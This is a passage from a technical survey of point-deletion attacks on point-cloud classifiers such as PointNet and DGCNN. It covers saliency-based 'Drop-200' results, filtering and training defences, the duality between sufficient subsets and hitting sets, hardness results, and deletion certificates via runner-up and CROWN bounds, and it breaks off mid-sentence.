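
A point outside the critical set supplies no feature, so its sum has no terms and its score is zero. In the six-point cloud, b, d and f all start with a score of zero, and b's score can change only after a is deleted. Points with zero scores rank below those whose removal should raise the loss and above those whose removal should lower it. An attack that ranked the points only once would therefore run out of points with positive scores and then have to choose arbitrarily among those with zero scores.

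Levi and Gilboa removed between 10% and 90% of the points in each ModelNet40 cloud, either at random or starting with the highest-ranked, and summarised PointNet's accuracy by the area under the curve. The area was 68.7 for random removal, 64.1 for ranking by critical points and 62.0 for ranking by gradients, where a lower number means more damage. They suggest that the two rankings did little more damage than random removal because the removal order becomes random once the whole critical set is gone.

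(In the full PointNet, a point that supplies a feature only in an alignment network can also have a non-zero score.)

### Accuracy after 200 deletions

Zheng tested the attack on ModelNet40 and on 3D-MNIST, which turns images of handwritten digits into point clouds. As a baseline for PointNet, Zheng also repeatedly deleted the points that supplied the most pooled features, which was the most damaging of several strategies based on the critical set. All clouds had 1,024 points. The table shows accuracy after 200 deletions, and its ranges cover random deletion of 0 to 200 points.

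| Data and network | Random | Most features supplied | Highest saliency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelNet40, PointNet | 87.7% | 58.1% | 44.3% |
| ModelNet40, PointNet++ | 88–90% | – | 58.5% |
| ModelNet40, DGCNN | 89–91% | – | 64.2% |
| 3D-MNIST, PointNet | 94.8% | 80.0% | 49.2% |
| 3D-MNIST, PointNet++ | 95–96% | – | 59.5% |
| 3D-MNIST, DGCNN | 96–97% | – | 76.4% |

At most 44.3% of the ModelNet40 objects can both be classified correctly by this PointNet and have a deletion radius of 200 or more. PointNet's accuracy stayed above 80% after 600 points were deleted at random, but fell close to zero when the attack deleted the same number.

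PointNet was the least robust of the three networks here, although it had the lowest relative error under random deletion in the benchmark by Ren and colleagues. Zheng suggests that DGCNN does better under attack because it combines local and global information, which may compensate for missing points. But the attack may also be weaker against DGCNN. Moving a point slightly usually leaves the lists of neighbours unchanged, so the gradient doesn't reflect how other points replace a deleted point in those lists.

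Deleting the points with the lowest scores raised ModelNet40 accuracy to 91.4% for PointNet, 91.1% for PointNet++ and 91.3% for DGCNN, and one round of scoring was enough. Zheng compares this to removing noise. But the score uses the true label, so it selects points whose removal favours the right answer. A user who doesn't know the label can't apply the method, so the gain of a few percentage points doesn't show that it would work as a practical filter.

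Zheng also tested PointNet++ and DGCNN on the clouds produced by attacking PointNet, and their accuracy still fell substantially. In *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022) report results for 100 deletions and add PointConv, another network that combines neighbouring points. Their published success rates include objects that the networks misclassified before the attack, so the table gives accuracy instead.

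| Network | 100 random deletions | 100 points chosen through PointNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| PointNet++ | 88.3% | 82.1% |
| DGCNN | 89.8% | 83.0% |
| PointConv | 89.0% | 84.4% |

Dropping points chosen by saliency lowers PointNet's accuracy by 26 percentage points more than dropping random points does, but the difference is only five to seven points for the other networks. Most of the harm therefore depends on the network.

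### Why saliency does more damage than counting features

Counting the features that a point supplies is equivalent to replacing every term in the chain-rule sum with 1. A point that supplies ten features with almost no influence on the class then outranks one that supplies a single decisive feature. Some features also count against the true class, so deleting the points that supply them can help the network classify correctly. Unlike a count, the saliency score includes both effects through the factor $\partial L/\partial u_j$.

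A count also leaves out the runner-up values, which point detachment uses. The saliency score doesn't contain them either, but the slope of a feature is a rough substitute, because a feature that falls quickly as the point moves inwards may also be much lower at neighbouring points.

This explanation is probably incomplete. Point detachment uses the head's gradient and the exact gap to the runner-up, yet PointNet's accuracy was still 67.6% after 200 deletions. Zheng's simple count lowered accuracy more. The comparison is uncertain because each study trained its own networks, but a more informative score for each single deletion evidently doesn't guarantee a stronger attack.

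Another likely reason is that high-saliency points form clusters, as Zheng observed. Deleting a cluster removes a feature's maximum together with its closest substitutes, as deleting a and b does in the six-point cloud. Counting tends to select prominent tips across the object and may leave their neighbours in place. Zheng did not test how much of the advantage came from clustering and how much from the head's weights.

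### Critical points as explanations

Researchers also use critical points and saliency scores to explain predictions, assuming that the points that most affect the network's output show why it made a prediction. Li and colleagues object that the critical set depends only on the layers up to the pooling. Replacing the head can change the predicted class but leaves the critical set the same.

Levi and Gilboa object that identifying the critical points leaves the rest of the cloud unranked. They propose scoring each point by the sum of the absolute values of its features before pooling. This sum measures a point's potential contribution, even if other points currently supply every maximum.

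In the six-point cloud, d and e each have a sum of 14, a and b have 12, c has 10 and f has 3. Deleting d and e leaves "chair" tied at 19, whereas "chair" stays in the lead after deleting any two critical points. In the removal test on PointNet, ranking points by this sum gave an area of 39.2, compared with 62.0 for gradients.

The sum doesn't depend on the head, so Li and colleagues' objection applies to it too. The sum's success suggests that, for PointNet, finding the possible substitutes matters more than knowing how the head weights each feature. This may not hold for small deletions, since the test averages over removals of up to 90%.

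Li and colleagues' own method trains a small additional network to find points that preserve the prediction, with a penalty on how much information it keeps. They compared several methods by removing the 500 points that each ranked highest from 1,024-point clouds and measuring DGCNN's accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy | Time per cloud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency, one round | 89.9% | 0.05 s |
| Saliency, 20 rounds | 79.9% | 0.85 s |
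| InfoCons, one round | 73.5% | 0.01 s |
| InfoCons, 20 rounds | 63.7% | 0.29 s |
| LIME3D, 1,000 runs of the network | 45.2% | 4.54 s |

LIME3D deletes different sets of points, records the network's output each time, and fits a simple model to estimate each point's influence. It did much more damage than the gradient method, which supports the suspicion that saliency understates DGCNN's weakness. Li and colleagues note that saliency can still work better when few points are deleted, because it uses the true label.

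They also warn that a drop in accuracy is an imperfect measure of a point's importance. The network may fail because removing points from certain places produced a cloud unlike anything in the training data. This is a serious problem for explanations but not for an attacker, who only needs the predicted class to change.

### When a missing part changes the object

Dropping points by saliency often removes a whole part of an object, such as the base of a lamp. Zheng shows a bench whose predicted class changes after it loses 5% of its points, and suggests that the remaining points can mislead people too. If a person would also misread those points, the network's new label is hardly an error.

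The objection affects what an accuracy of 44.3% means for safety, since some of the misclassified objects may no longer be recognisable to people. Zheng relies on selected pictures and doesn't measure how well people classify the remaining points. The objection doesn't affect the deletion radius, which concerns only the network's output.

In transfer tests by Naderi and colleagues, PointNet misclassified 40.0% of the clouds after 100 deletions chosen through PointNet, and PointNet++ misclassified 17.9% of the same clouds. At least 22% of the test clouds were therefore misclassified by PointNet but still contained enough information for PointNet++ to classify them correctly. Truly ambiguous objects can't account for those errors, though they may account for a larger share of errors after 200 deletions.

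### Predicting the points from geometry alone

Naderi and colleagues asked whether an attacker could predict which points to drop without any access to the target network. They described each point by 14 geometric measurements, including its distance from the centroid, the number of points within a radius of 0.1, and its distance from a weighted average of its neighbours. They used these measurements in a linear regression to predict saliency scores computed on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. For the attack, they averaged the regression weights for the three networks.

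The regression explained about 94% of the variation in the scores, but this figure overstates how well it predicts them, because it covers only points that the researchers had already selected for their high scores. When the method had to find the top 200 points itself, it identified just over half of them, compared with about 20% by chance. Distance from the centroid also predicts the scores partly by construction, because the saliency formula multiplies by a power of the distance from the centre.

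Accuracy after 200 deletions was as follows:

| Network | Random | Predicted from geometry | True saliency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointNet | 85.9% | 61.9% | 33.0% |
| PointNet++ | 88.6% | 74.3% | 61.8% |
| DGCNN | 88.7% | 64.9% | 56.5% |
| PointConv | 88.1% | 69.9% | 64.1% |

PointConv is the fairest test because Naderi and colleagues did not use it to fit the weights. Geometry alone caused most of the damage on PointConv, and computing the attack took 0.06 seconds per cloud instead of 1.41. Access to the network made a much bigger difference on PointNet. This fits the transfer results, which also suggest that PointNet has weaknesses other networks don't share.

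### Recent defences against "Drop-200"

Later papers often call this attack "Drop-200". Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, used it to test a network built on PointCLIP V2, which compares point clouds with text descriptions of the classes. They trained small sets of extra inputs, called prompts, to make the network's features match those of an image model, a text model and a stronger point cloud model. The training data included clouds with adversarially shifted points.

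*3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes the classification head instead. The head assigns each class a direction, with equal angles between every pair of directions, and training pulls each class's features towards its direction. The method also filters out outliers before classification. Both papers date from November 2025.

| Defence and network | Clean accuracy, before → after | Drop-200 accuracy, before → after |
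| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts, PointCLIP V2 | 71.0% → 90.5% | 53.0% → 78.3% |
| 3D-ANC, PointNet | 86.2% → 87.1% | 65.0% → 80.4% |
| 3D-ANC, DGCNN | 88.9% → 90.9% | 69.6% → 84.6% |
| 3D-ANC, PCT | 89.6% → 91.0% | 82.9% → 82.2% |

Much of the 25-point gain from the prompts comes from better accuracy on clean data. The attack lowered the original network's accuracy by 18 percentage points and the defended network's by 12. Adversarial training is a fairer comparison, and it reached 90.0% on clean data and 72.5% under the attack. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, adversarial training reached 80.4% and the prompts 77.7%.

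3D-ANC reduced PointNet's accuracy loss under the attack from 21 to 7 percentage points, with little change in clean accuracy. It did not help PCT, the network with self-attention. Huang and colleagues also found that adversarial training on shifted points lowered PointNet's Drop-200 accuracy from 65.0% to 36.3%, whereas Gu and colleagues found the opposite effect. Robustness to shifted points therefore doesn't reliably carry over to deleted points.

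Gu and colleagues describe their main tests as white-box, meaning the attacker has full access to the model, but they used standard attacks with default settings and describe none designed to defeat their defence. Huang and colleagues tuned the attack settings on a small validation set, but their main experiments don't include an attack tailored to the new head or the outlier filter. A deletion attack that exploited these changes could do more damage.

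The results also depend heavily on each study's version of the attack. For undefended networks on ModelNet40, accuracy after 200 deletions varies widely:

| Study | Points per cloud | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zheng | 1,024 | 44.3% | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Naderi and colleagues | 1,024 | 33.0% | 61.8% | 56.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2,048 | 65.0% | – | 69.6% |
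| Gu and colleagues | 1,024 | – | 88.6% | – |

Huang and colleagues deleted only about a tenth of each cloud, because their clouds had twice as many points. In the study by Gu and colleagues, the attack lowered PointNet++'s accuracy by less than four percentage points, so their version of the attack may be weaker. An accuracy of 80% on Drop-200 is hard to interpret without the undefended result from the same study.

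In May 2026, Alonso and colleagues described a newer defence that adds estimates of local curvature and density to each point's coordinates and trains the network to give consistent predictions when an object rotates or its points shift slightly. It raised accuracy under attack on ModelNet40 by an average of 20 percentage points, but that figure covers several kinds of attack and doesn't isolate deletion. Like estimated surface normals, the added features depend on neighbouring points, so Theorem 2 doesn't cover a PointNet that uses them.

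### Defences that filter points

Filtering is a natural defence against added points, but against deletion it can make matters worse. Naderi and colleagues tested four defences on PointConv after deleting the 100 points with the highest saliency:

| Defence | No attack | 100 points deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.5% | 78.0% |
| Random removal | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| Outlier removal | 87.3% | 69.3% |
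| DUP-Net (outlier removal, then added points) | 78.7% | 63.8% |
| IF-Defense (surface reconstruction) | 87.7% | 84.4% |

Of the four defences, only IF-Defense, which tries to reconstruct the surface before classification, improved accuracy under attack, and the other three lowered it. Huang and colleagues, however, found that outlier removal raised PointNet's Drop-200 accuracy from 65.0% to 69.0%. Naderi and colleagues describe no attack adapted to any of the four defences.

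Levi and Gilboa (2023), in *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing*, go further and deliberately discard the most influential points. They measure influence by the number of pooled features that a point supplies, the same count as in Zheng's baseline. If $p_i$ is point i's share of the total, the focus of the network on a cloud of n points is

$$\text{focus} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln n}.$$

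Focus is 0 when all points have equal influence and 1 when a single point has all the influence. The defence keeps the (1 − focus) × n least influential points, rounded down, and classifies those. During training, the network sees only the least influential points of each object, so it learns to classify without the others.

The filter is mainly meant to protect against stray points, which often supply many features. When a classifier was trained and tested on 600 points per cloud, it reached 91.0% accuracy on clean data using the least influential points and 91.1% using the most influential. After stray points were added, accuracy was 90.3% with the least influential points and 43.2% with the most influential. Influence tends to be spread more evenly when parts of an object are missing, so the filter discards fewer points from incomplete objects.

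Levi and Gilboa also tested the filter against an attack that slides points along the surface. The filter reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 72.0% on PointNet and from 99.3% to 37.5% on DGCNN. The attacker used the same network as the defender to decide how to move the points, but Levi and Gilboa don't describe an attack designed to manipulate the filter, and they didn't test Drop-200.

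The six-point cloud shows how an attacker might exploit the filter, although this example is not from the paper. Points a, c and e each have a third of the influence, so the focus is about 0.39 and the filter keeps three points. These are b, d and f, whose sum of 20 is still enough for "chair".

Now suppose the attacker deletes d. Without the filter, this deletion has no effect. With it, three points are again kept: b, f and one of a, c or e, which tie for influence. The sum is 14 with a, 18 with c and 19 with e, so "chair" loses its lead in every case. The deletion radius falls from 1 without the filter to 0 with it. A network trained with the filter might classify the remaining points correctly, but the critical set of the full cloud no longer guarantees an unchanged prediction, because the filter discards that set.

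## What the critical set certifies and what it does not

Theorem 2 and a deletion certificate each guarantee that a prediction survives certain deletions, but not the same ones. Suppose a basic PointNet assigns class y to the cloud S, and we delete a set of points D from S, leaving at least one point.

$$\text{Theorem 2:}\quad D \cap C_S = \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; S \setminus D \text{ gets class } y$$

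$$\text{Certificate for } k\text{:}\quad |D| \le k \;\Rightarrow\; S \setminus D \text{ gets class } y$$

Theorem 2 covers the loss of any number of non-critical points, sometimes three-quarters of a cloud at once, but not the loss of even one critical point. A certificate covers the loss of any points, critical or not, up to a fixed number.

### One critical point can decide the class

Theorem 2 doesn't imply a certificate for any k of 1 or more, because a certificate for k = 1 must cover the deletion of each critical point. The six-point cloud shows how little the critical set determines. The rival class has had a constant score of 19 so far, but suppose we vary it:

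| Rival's score | Critical set | Deletion radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23.5 | {a, c, e} | 0 |
| 19 | {a, c, e} | 1 |
| 2 | {a, c, e} | 5 |

If the rival score is 23.5, deleting a lowers the sum from 24 to 23 and changes the class. If the rival score is 2, f alone is enough for "chair", because its features add up to 3. Unlike the critical set, the radius depends on the head, so C_S alone does not determine it.

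The size of C_S also does not determine how robust the classifier is to deleted points. If one point had the largest value of every feature, deleting all the others would leave the class unchanged, but deleting that one point might change it. Orlin, Schulz and Udwani (2015), in *Robust Monotone Submodular Function Maximization*, describe the same problem for sensors that cover an area. In their example, two sets of k sensors each have a total value of 1. The value of one set drops to 0 if a particular sensor fails, while the value of the other drops only to 1 − 1/k, whichever sensor fails.

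Ties are an exception (this is a derivation, not a published result). If S contains k + 1 pairwise disjoint critical sets, any k deletions leave at least one of them whole, so the global feature stays the same. The version of the six-point cloud that lists every point twice has two such sets, so its global feature is certified against any one deletion (k = 1). A cloud without ties has only one critical set, so the argument gives k = 0.

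### When the missing points are predictable

Theorem 2 is useful by itself when someone knows in advance which points might be lost. A program that thins a cloud to save memory chooses the points itself, so it can keep C_S and drop any of the others. A robot's arm might also always block the same part of its camera's view, hiding 500 points of an object. Theorem 2 requires only that none of those 500 points be critical, whereas a certificate would have to hold for every possible set of 500 points.

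That check needs the full cloud S. A scanner that has already lost points provides only the remaining set T, whose critical set may differ from that of S. Theorem 2 can still help if the lost points must have been in a known region R, although Qi and colleagues don't use it this way. Suppose no feature exceeds its pooled value $u_j(T)$ anywhere in R. Then R lies inside N_T, so S contains C_T and lies inside N_T. Theorem 2 applied to T then implies that S and T get the same scores.

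In the six-point cloud, this works if T is {a, c, e}, because none of the lost points b, d and f exceeds (9, 7, 8) in any feature. It fails if T is {b, d, f}, whose first pooled feature is 8, because the lost point a has a value of 9 for that feature. For a real network, a proof would need an upper bound on every feature over the whole region, not just at sampled positions.

### Keeping the class with fewer points

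Theorem 2 guarantees that every entry of the global feature is preserved, which is usually more than is needed to keep the predicted class the same. A subset A of S is sufficient if deleting any points outside A leaves the predicted class unchanged, as long as at least one point remains for the network to classify. By Theorem 2, C_S is always sufficient, but much smaller sets may be sufficient too.

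Running the network on A alone does not show that A is sufficient, because the predicted class can change when some points are deleted and change back when more are. Suppose the score for "chair" is 18 + 2|u₁ − 8| and the rival class's score is 19. The full cloud has u₁ = 9, so "chair" scores 20 and the network predicts it. Deleting a lowers u₁ to 8 and the "chair" score to 18, so the network predicts the rival. Deleting b as well lowers u₁ to 3 and raises the "chair" score to 28, so the network predicts "chair" again. The remaining set {c, d, e, f} gets the right class but is not sufficient, because adding b back changes the prediction.

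With the usual head, which adds up the three features, deletions can only lower the score. A subset is then sufficient exactly when its own sum is above 19. Four sufficient subsets are minimal, meaning that they stop being sufficient if they lose any point:

| Minimal sufficient subset | Pooled features | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {a, d} | (9, 6, 6) | 21 |
| {a, e} | (9, 3, 8) | 20 |
| {b, d} | (8, 6, 6) | 20 |
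| {b, c, e} | (8, 7, 8) | 23 |

The critical set {a, c, e} is missing from the table because "chair" still wins without c. The set {b, d} is sufficient although it contains no critical points. The difference in size between the critical set and a sufficient set can be far greater in a real network. If the same class wins for every non-empty subset of a cloud, any single point is sufficient, while C_S can still have up to 1,024 points.

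So protecting a prediction does not require protecting the whole critical set. If a and d are kept, deleting any or all of the other four points does not change the prediction. In *The Multiple Resource Probabilistic Interdiction Median Problem*, Losada, Scaparra and colleagues (2010) attribute a similar result about supply networks to Church and Scaparra. The best protection plan must include at least one of the facilities that an attacker would choose to destroy, but it need not include all of them.

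### Explanations with altered or absent inputs

Researchers who study formal explanations of neural networks use nearly the same concept. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) defines a sufficient reason as a set of inputs whose values, when fixed, determine the prediction. It distinguishes three versions by what happens to the other inputs. In the baseline version, the other inputs take one fixed value, such as a mask token in a language model. In the probabilistic version, the other inputs take random values and the prediction must hold with high probability. In the robust version, the prediction must hold for every value the other inputs are allowed to take.

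The definition of a sufficient subset for point clouds is closest to the robust version, because the class must stay the same whichever of the other points are deleted. Unlike in that version, each of the other points is either unchanged or absent, so nobody has to choose a replacement value for a missing point. Bassan and his co-authors warn that replacement values can create inputs unlike the training data, which can make a test of sufficiency misleading. A thinned cloud may also look unlike the training data, but the deletion threat model allows exactly such inputs.

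For a basic PointNet, withstanding alteration is a stronger property than withstanding deletion, although this too is a derivation. If fixing A preserves the class wherever the other points move, then A also withstands deletion of those points, because max pooling ignores duplicates and moving a point exactly onto a point of A has the same effect as deleting it. The converse is false because C_S withstands every deletion of non-critical points, but a non-critical point that moves outside N_S can raise a feature and change the class. Many explanation methods allow only small movements, and their guarantees don't carry over to deletion because a small movement may not reach any point of A.

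*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) describes a standard way to find a minimal explanation. The method starts with all the inputs and tries dropping each one in turn, leaving it out if the rest are still sufficient. On the six-point cloud, trying the points in alphabetical order ends with {b, d}. Trying a and d first ends with {b, c, e}, which is minimal but not the smallest. For PointNet, the search could start from C_S, which is already sufficient, and here it would end with {a, e}.

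Finding the smallest explanation is harder. For general networks, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and each check is NP-hard. When deletions can only lower the margin, as in the usual six-point example, one run of the network on A is enough to check whether A is sufficient, but this shortcut is not generally available for a trained head.

### Sufficient subsets and harmful deletions

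Sufficient subsets determine the deletion radius. The smallest deletion that changes the class has the same size as the smallest set that contains at least one point of every sufficient subset. Mathematicians call a set of this kind a hitting set. The proof has two parts:

1. Let D be a deletion that changes the class, and let A be any sufficient subset. If D contained no point of A, then S \ D would lie between A and S and keep class y. So D contains a point of every sufficient subset.
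2. Let H be any hitting set. S \ H has no point in common with H, so it can't be sufficient. Some non-empty set T between S \ H and S therefore gets a different class. Deleting S \ T changes the class, and all of those points belong to H.

Every class-changing deletion is therefore a hitting set, and every hitting set contains a class-changing deletion. So the smallest class-changing deletion and the smallest hitting set have the same size, and the deletion radius is that size minus one. If no deletion changes the class, the empty set is sufficient, no hitting set exists and the radius is n − 1. The proof doesn't use max pooling, so the result holds for any classifier that accepts every non-empty subset of its input.

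For the six-point cloud, checking the four minimal sufficient subsets is enough. No single point belongs to all four, since a is missing from {b, d}, d from {a, e}, and the other points from {a, d}. Deleting either {a, b} or {d, e} removes at least one point from every subset, so the smallest class-changing deletion has two points and the radius is 1.

This duality comes from earlier work. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019), proved that every explanation of a prediction conflicts with every counterexample to it, meaning that the two differ in the value of at least one feature. They trace the idea to Reiter's work on fault diagnosis in the 1980s. Their explanations hold across all possible inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023), state the version for a single input, in which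 minimal explanations and minimal sets of changes are each other's minimal hitting sets. We can apply this version to deletion by giving each point a switch that is on in the full cloud and off when the point is deleted.

Ignatiev and his co-authors illustrated their theorem with small networks that tell a handwritten 5 from a 6. They let only a patch of 20 pixels vary and found 20 explanations for a "5", each consisting of one pixel. A counterexample has to conflict with all 20 explanations, so it must change every pixel in the patch. They found exactly one counterexample, and it changed all 20 pixels. The prediction was hard to change within that patch because keeping any one of the pixels unchanged was enough to preserve it.

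A related result in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) is that an input belongs to some minimal explanation exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of changes. In the six-point cloud, the minimal deletions that change the class are {a, b}, {d, e} and {a, c, d}. Together these sets contain every point except f, as do the minimal sufficient subsets. Points b and d therefore matter to the class even though neither is critical.

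The duality can also be used to prove a certificate. If a cloud has r sufficient subsets, no two of which share a point, then a class-changing deletion must remove at least one point from each, so the radius is at least r − 1. The subsets {a, e} and {b, d} show that the radius is at least 1, and deleting {a, b} changes the class, so the radius is exactly 1.

Dovrat and colleagues deleted the entire critical set, and PointNet still classified most objects correctly. This does not prove that the remaining points form a sufficient subset, which together with C_S would prove a certificate for k = 1. The experiment tested only the remaining points by themselves. With 429 critical points, there are 2⁴²⁹ sets between the remaining points and the full cloud, and any of the untested ones could get a different class.

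### Why the exact worst case is hard

The earlier example of people and friendships showed that finding the smallest class-changing deletion is NP-hard. The same construction also shows what problem an attacker with a fixed budget of k deletions has to solve. The construction turns any graph into a cloud with one point per vertex and one feature per edge, where each feature is 1 only at the edge's two endpoints. A large enough ReLU network can produce these features because it can fit any values at finitely many distinct positions. Let the score of class y be the sum of the pooled features and the rival's score be constant.

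If e(D) is the number of edges with both ends in D, the margin after the deletion is

$$m(S \setminus D) = m(S) - e(D).$$

Finding the most harmful k deletions therefore means finding the k vertices with the most edges among them, which is the densest-k-subgraph problem. That problem is well studied, but the reduction to it is a derivation, not a published result about PointNet.

Tinguely and van der Heijden (2026), in *Approximation and Hardness for the Data Validation Problem*, describe the problem as strongly NP-hard and W[1]-hard. Trying every set of k points takes roughly nᵏ steps. Because the problem is W[1]-hard, researchers don't expect an algorithm in which the power of n stays fixed as k grows, so small values of k probably don't make it easy.

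An approximate answer could still give a certificate. Suppose an algorithm always finds a deletion that does at least 1/α of the greatest possible damage. Multiplying the damage it finds by α gives an upper limit on the damage from any k deletions. If this limit is below the margin, no k deletions can change the class. But the results that Tinguely and van der Heijden collect rule out a polynomial-time algorithm with any constant α, even for graphs that contain k vertices all joined to one another. These results assume more than P ≠ NP. Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi (2026) point out in *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* that nobody has proved it NP-hard to approximate the problem even to within a factor of 1.001.

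Features that respond at only two points are artificial, since a trained feature usually responds over a whole region. If each feature is 1 at t points, it drops only when all t are deleted, so the attacker faces a version of the problem in which each edge joins t vertices. The ordinary graph problem is the case t = 2. Laekhanukit and his co-authors also use the general version.

The hardness also depends on the number of features K growing with the graph. If K is fixed, each pooled feature can take at most n values, so there are at most nᴷ possible global features. The largest subset that could produce a given global feature consists of all the points whose features nowhere exceed it, and this subset is easy to find. Checking every possible global feature therefore takes time polynomial in n, but it is impractical. With n = K = 1,024, there are about 10³⁰⁸² combinations to check, far more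 than the 10³⁰⁸ subsets of the cloud.

### Why individual clouds can still have useful bounds

Unless P = NP, NP-hardness rules out a fast method that gives the exact answer for every cloud and network. A certificate only has to bound the damage for one cloud, and the bound need not be exact.

In the graph example, k vertices can have at most k(k − 1)/2 edges among them. If the margin is 50, any ten deletions lower it by at most 45, so the radius is at least 10. Proving this doesn't require searching for the worst ten points. The bound improves if we know more about the graph. If no vertex has more than four edges, k deletions remove at most 2k edges, because the k deleted vertices have at most 4k edge ends in total and each lost edge accounts for two of them. With the same margin of 50, the radius is then at least 24.

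Individual cases of a hard problem can also be easy to solve exactly, as with the r-interdiction median problem, in which an attacker closes r facilities to make customers travel as far as possible to the nearest one still open. If the head adds up the pooled features with non-negative weights, choosing the worst deletions has the same structure, though this comparison isn't from the literature on point clouds. Points correspond to facilities, features to customers, and a runner-up value to the distance to the next-nearest facility.

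Losada and her co-authors studied a version in which attacks can fail. With their first formulation, they could not prove optimality within a few hours for many problems of realistic size. When they reformulated it as a network flow problem, they solved every test case in negligible time. *Efficient Solution Methods for a General r-Interdiction Median Problem with Fortification* also reports exact solutions for a generalised version. These methods don't apply directly to PointNet, whose head has hidden layers and weights of both signs.

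The hitting-set approach requires finding a smallest hitting set, which is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimisation solvers can do it in practice. For a point cloud, finding the sufficient subsets may be harder. An incomplete list can still be useful, because a class-changing deletion must include at least one point from every subset on it. If the smallest hitting set for the listed subsets has six points, the deletion radius is at least five, however many sufficient subsets are missing.

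## Computing a deletion certificate from the pooled features

In a basic PointNet, deleting points can affect the class scores only through the global feature. To certify k deletions, it is enough to find a region that contains u(T) for every set T left after at most k deletions, and to prove that the head γ predicts the same class y throughout that region. The constructions below do this for a PointNet without alignment networks. They are derivations, not published results, except where the text names a source. No published deletion certificate seems to use PointNet's pooled features this way, although closely related certificates exist for text and graphs.

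### Bounds from runner-up values

Let $u_j^{(r)}(S)$ be the r-th largest value of feature j in the cloud, counting tied values separately. If T is what remains after at most k deletions, then

$$u_j^{(k+1)}(S) \;\le\; u_j(T) \;\le\; u_j(S).$$

The upper limit holds because T is a subset of S. The lower limit holds because k deletions leave at least one of the k + 1 points with the highest values of feature j. An attacker who deletes the top k of these points reaches the lower limit exactly, so no narrower interval is correct for that feature alone. Sorting the values of each feature once gives the limits for every k.

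Together, the K intervals form a box that contains every possible u(T). In the six-point cloud, the box for k = 1 runs from (8, 6, 6) to (9, 7, 8). The score for "chair" is lowest at the bottom corner, where the sum is 20 and the margin is 1, so the cloud has a certificate for one deletion. For k = 2, the bottom corner is (3, 3, 3) and the margin there is 9 − 19 = −10, so the result is inconclusive. The lowest margins actually possible are 3 after one deletion (of e) and −1 after two (of a and b).

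Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, used a similar idea for a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They computed the network's internal vectors for every possible deletion of a single word and took the smallest and largest value of each entry. Applied to max pooling with k = 1, this rule gives exactly the runner-up box. For longer deletions, they relied on the network's attention step, which outputs a weighted average of word vectors, so each entry stays between the smallest and largest word values however many words are missing. The equivalent lower bound for max pooling would be the lowest value of each feature in the whole cloud, which is far too low to be useful for small k.

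Their guarantee also concerns a different property. They wanted to prove that the network never becomes more confident when words are missing, whereas a deletion certificate requires the predicted class to stay the same.

### Passing the box through the head

The six-point head is a plain sum, so its lowest score is at the bottom corner of the box. A real head has hidden layers and weights of both signs, and its worst point could be anywhere in the box. Interval bound propagation, the method that Welbl and colleagues used, handles this one layer at a time. If the inputs $v_j$ of a linear layer lie between $\ell_j$ and $t_j$, then its i-th output is at least

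$$b_i + \sum_j \big( \max(W_{ij}, 0)\, \ell_j + \min(W_{ij}, 0)\, t_j \big),$$

and swapping $\ell_j$ and $t_j$ gives the upper limit. A ReLU layer replaces any negative limit with zero. The cost is about that of two ordinary runs of the head.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) points out that interval methods need fixed-size inputs, so they can't directly handle deletions that change the length of a text. PointNet avoids this problem if the intervals start after the pooling layer, because the global feature has K entries regardless of how many points remain.

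Interval bounds are often loose because they treat each quantity separately. Suppose the rival class in the six-point example had a score of $u_1 + 8$ instead of a constant. After one deletion, "chair" scores at least 20 and the rival at most 17, so separate bounds guarantee a margin of 3. But the margin itself is $u_2 + u_3 - 8$, since $u_1$ cancels out, and it is at least 6 + 6 − 8 = 4 in the box. (The true worst case is 5.)

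Linear bounds preserve more of these relationships. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe a program that computes such bounds with the CROWN method. The program adds the difference between two class scores as a final linear layer, so shared terms cancel as in the example. It then works backwards through the network and replaces each ReLU whose input can have either sign with two straight lines, one above it and one below.

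For example, when k = 1, the hidden unit ReLU($u_1 + u_2 + u_3 - 19$) has an input z between 1 and 5. The ReLU leaves these values unchanged, so bounding it adds no error. When k = 2, z lies between −10 and 5. The line (z + 10)/3 then bounds the ReLU from above, and the line αz bounds it from below for any slope α between 0 and 1. The α-CROWN method adjusts these slopes to tighten the bound.

Luna supports fully connected layers, batch normalisation and ReLU, the operations a PointNet head uses. LeCates and Wu note that floating-point rounding can affect the guarantees, so a certificate may be unreliable if its margin is very close to zero.

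### Sharing the deletion budget

The runner-up bound would be loose even with a perfect analysis of the head, because the box lowers every feature as if all k deletions had targeted that feature. In the six-point cloud, the box for k = 1 contains (8, 6, 6), although reaching that vector requires deleting three points, a, c and e. In a trained network, lowering all 1,024 features to their runner-up values requires deleting the entire critical set, typically hundreds of points.

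Accuracy fell only slightly when Dovrat and colleagues deleted the whole critical set. Barring ties, that deletion lowers every feature to its runner-up value or below, so the head probably still predicts the right class at the bottom corner of the box for k = 1 for most objects. This gives some reason to expect certification to succeed at k = 1, but it is not a proof, because the head may do worse elsewhere in the box.

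A better bound uses the fact that a feature drops only if its winner is among the deleted points. Suppose CROWN has shown that the margin is at least $w \cdot u(T) + b$ for every u(T) in the box. Let $x_j$ be the chosen winner of feature j, and give each critical point x the loss

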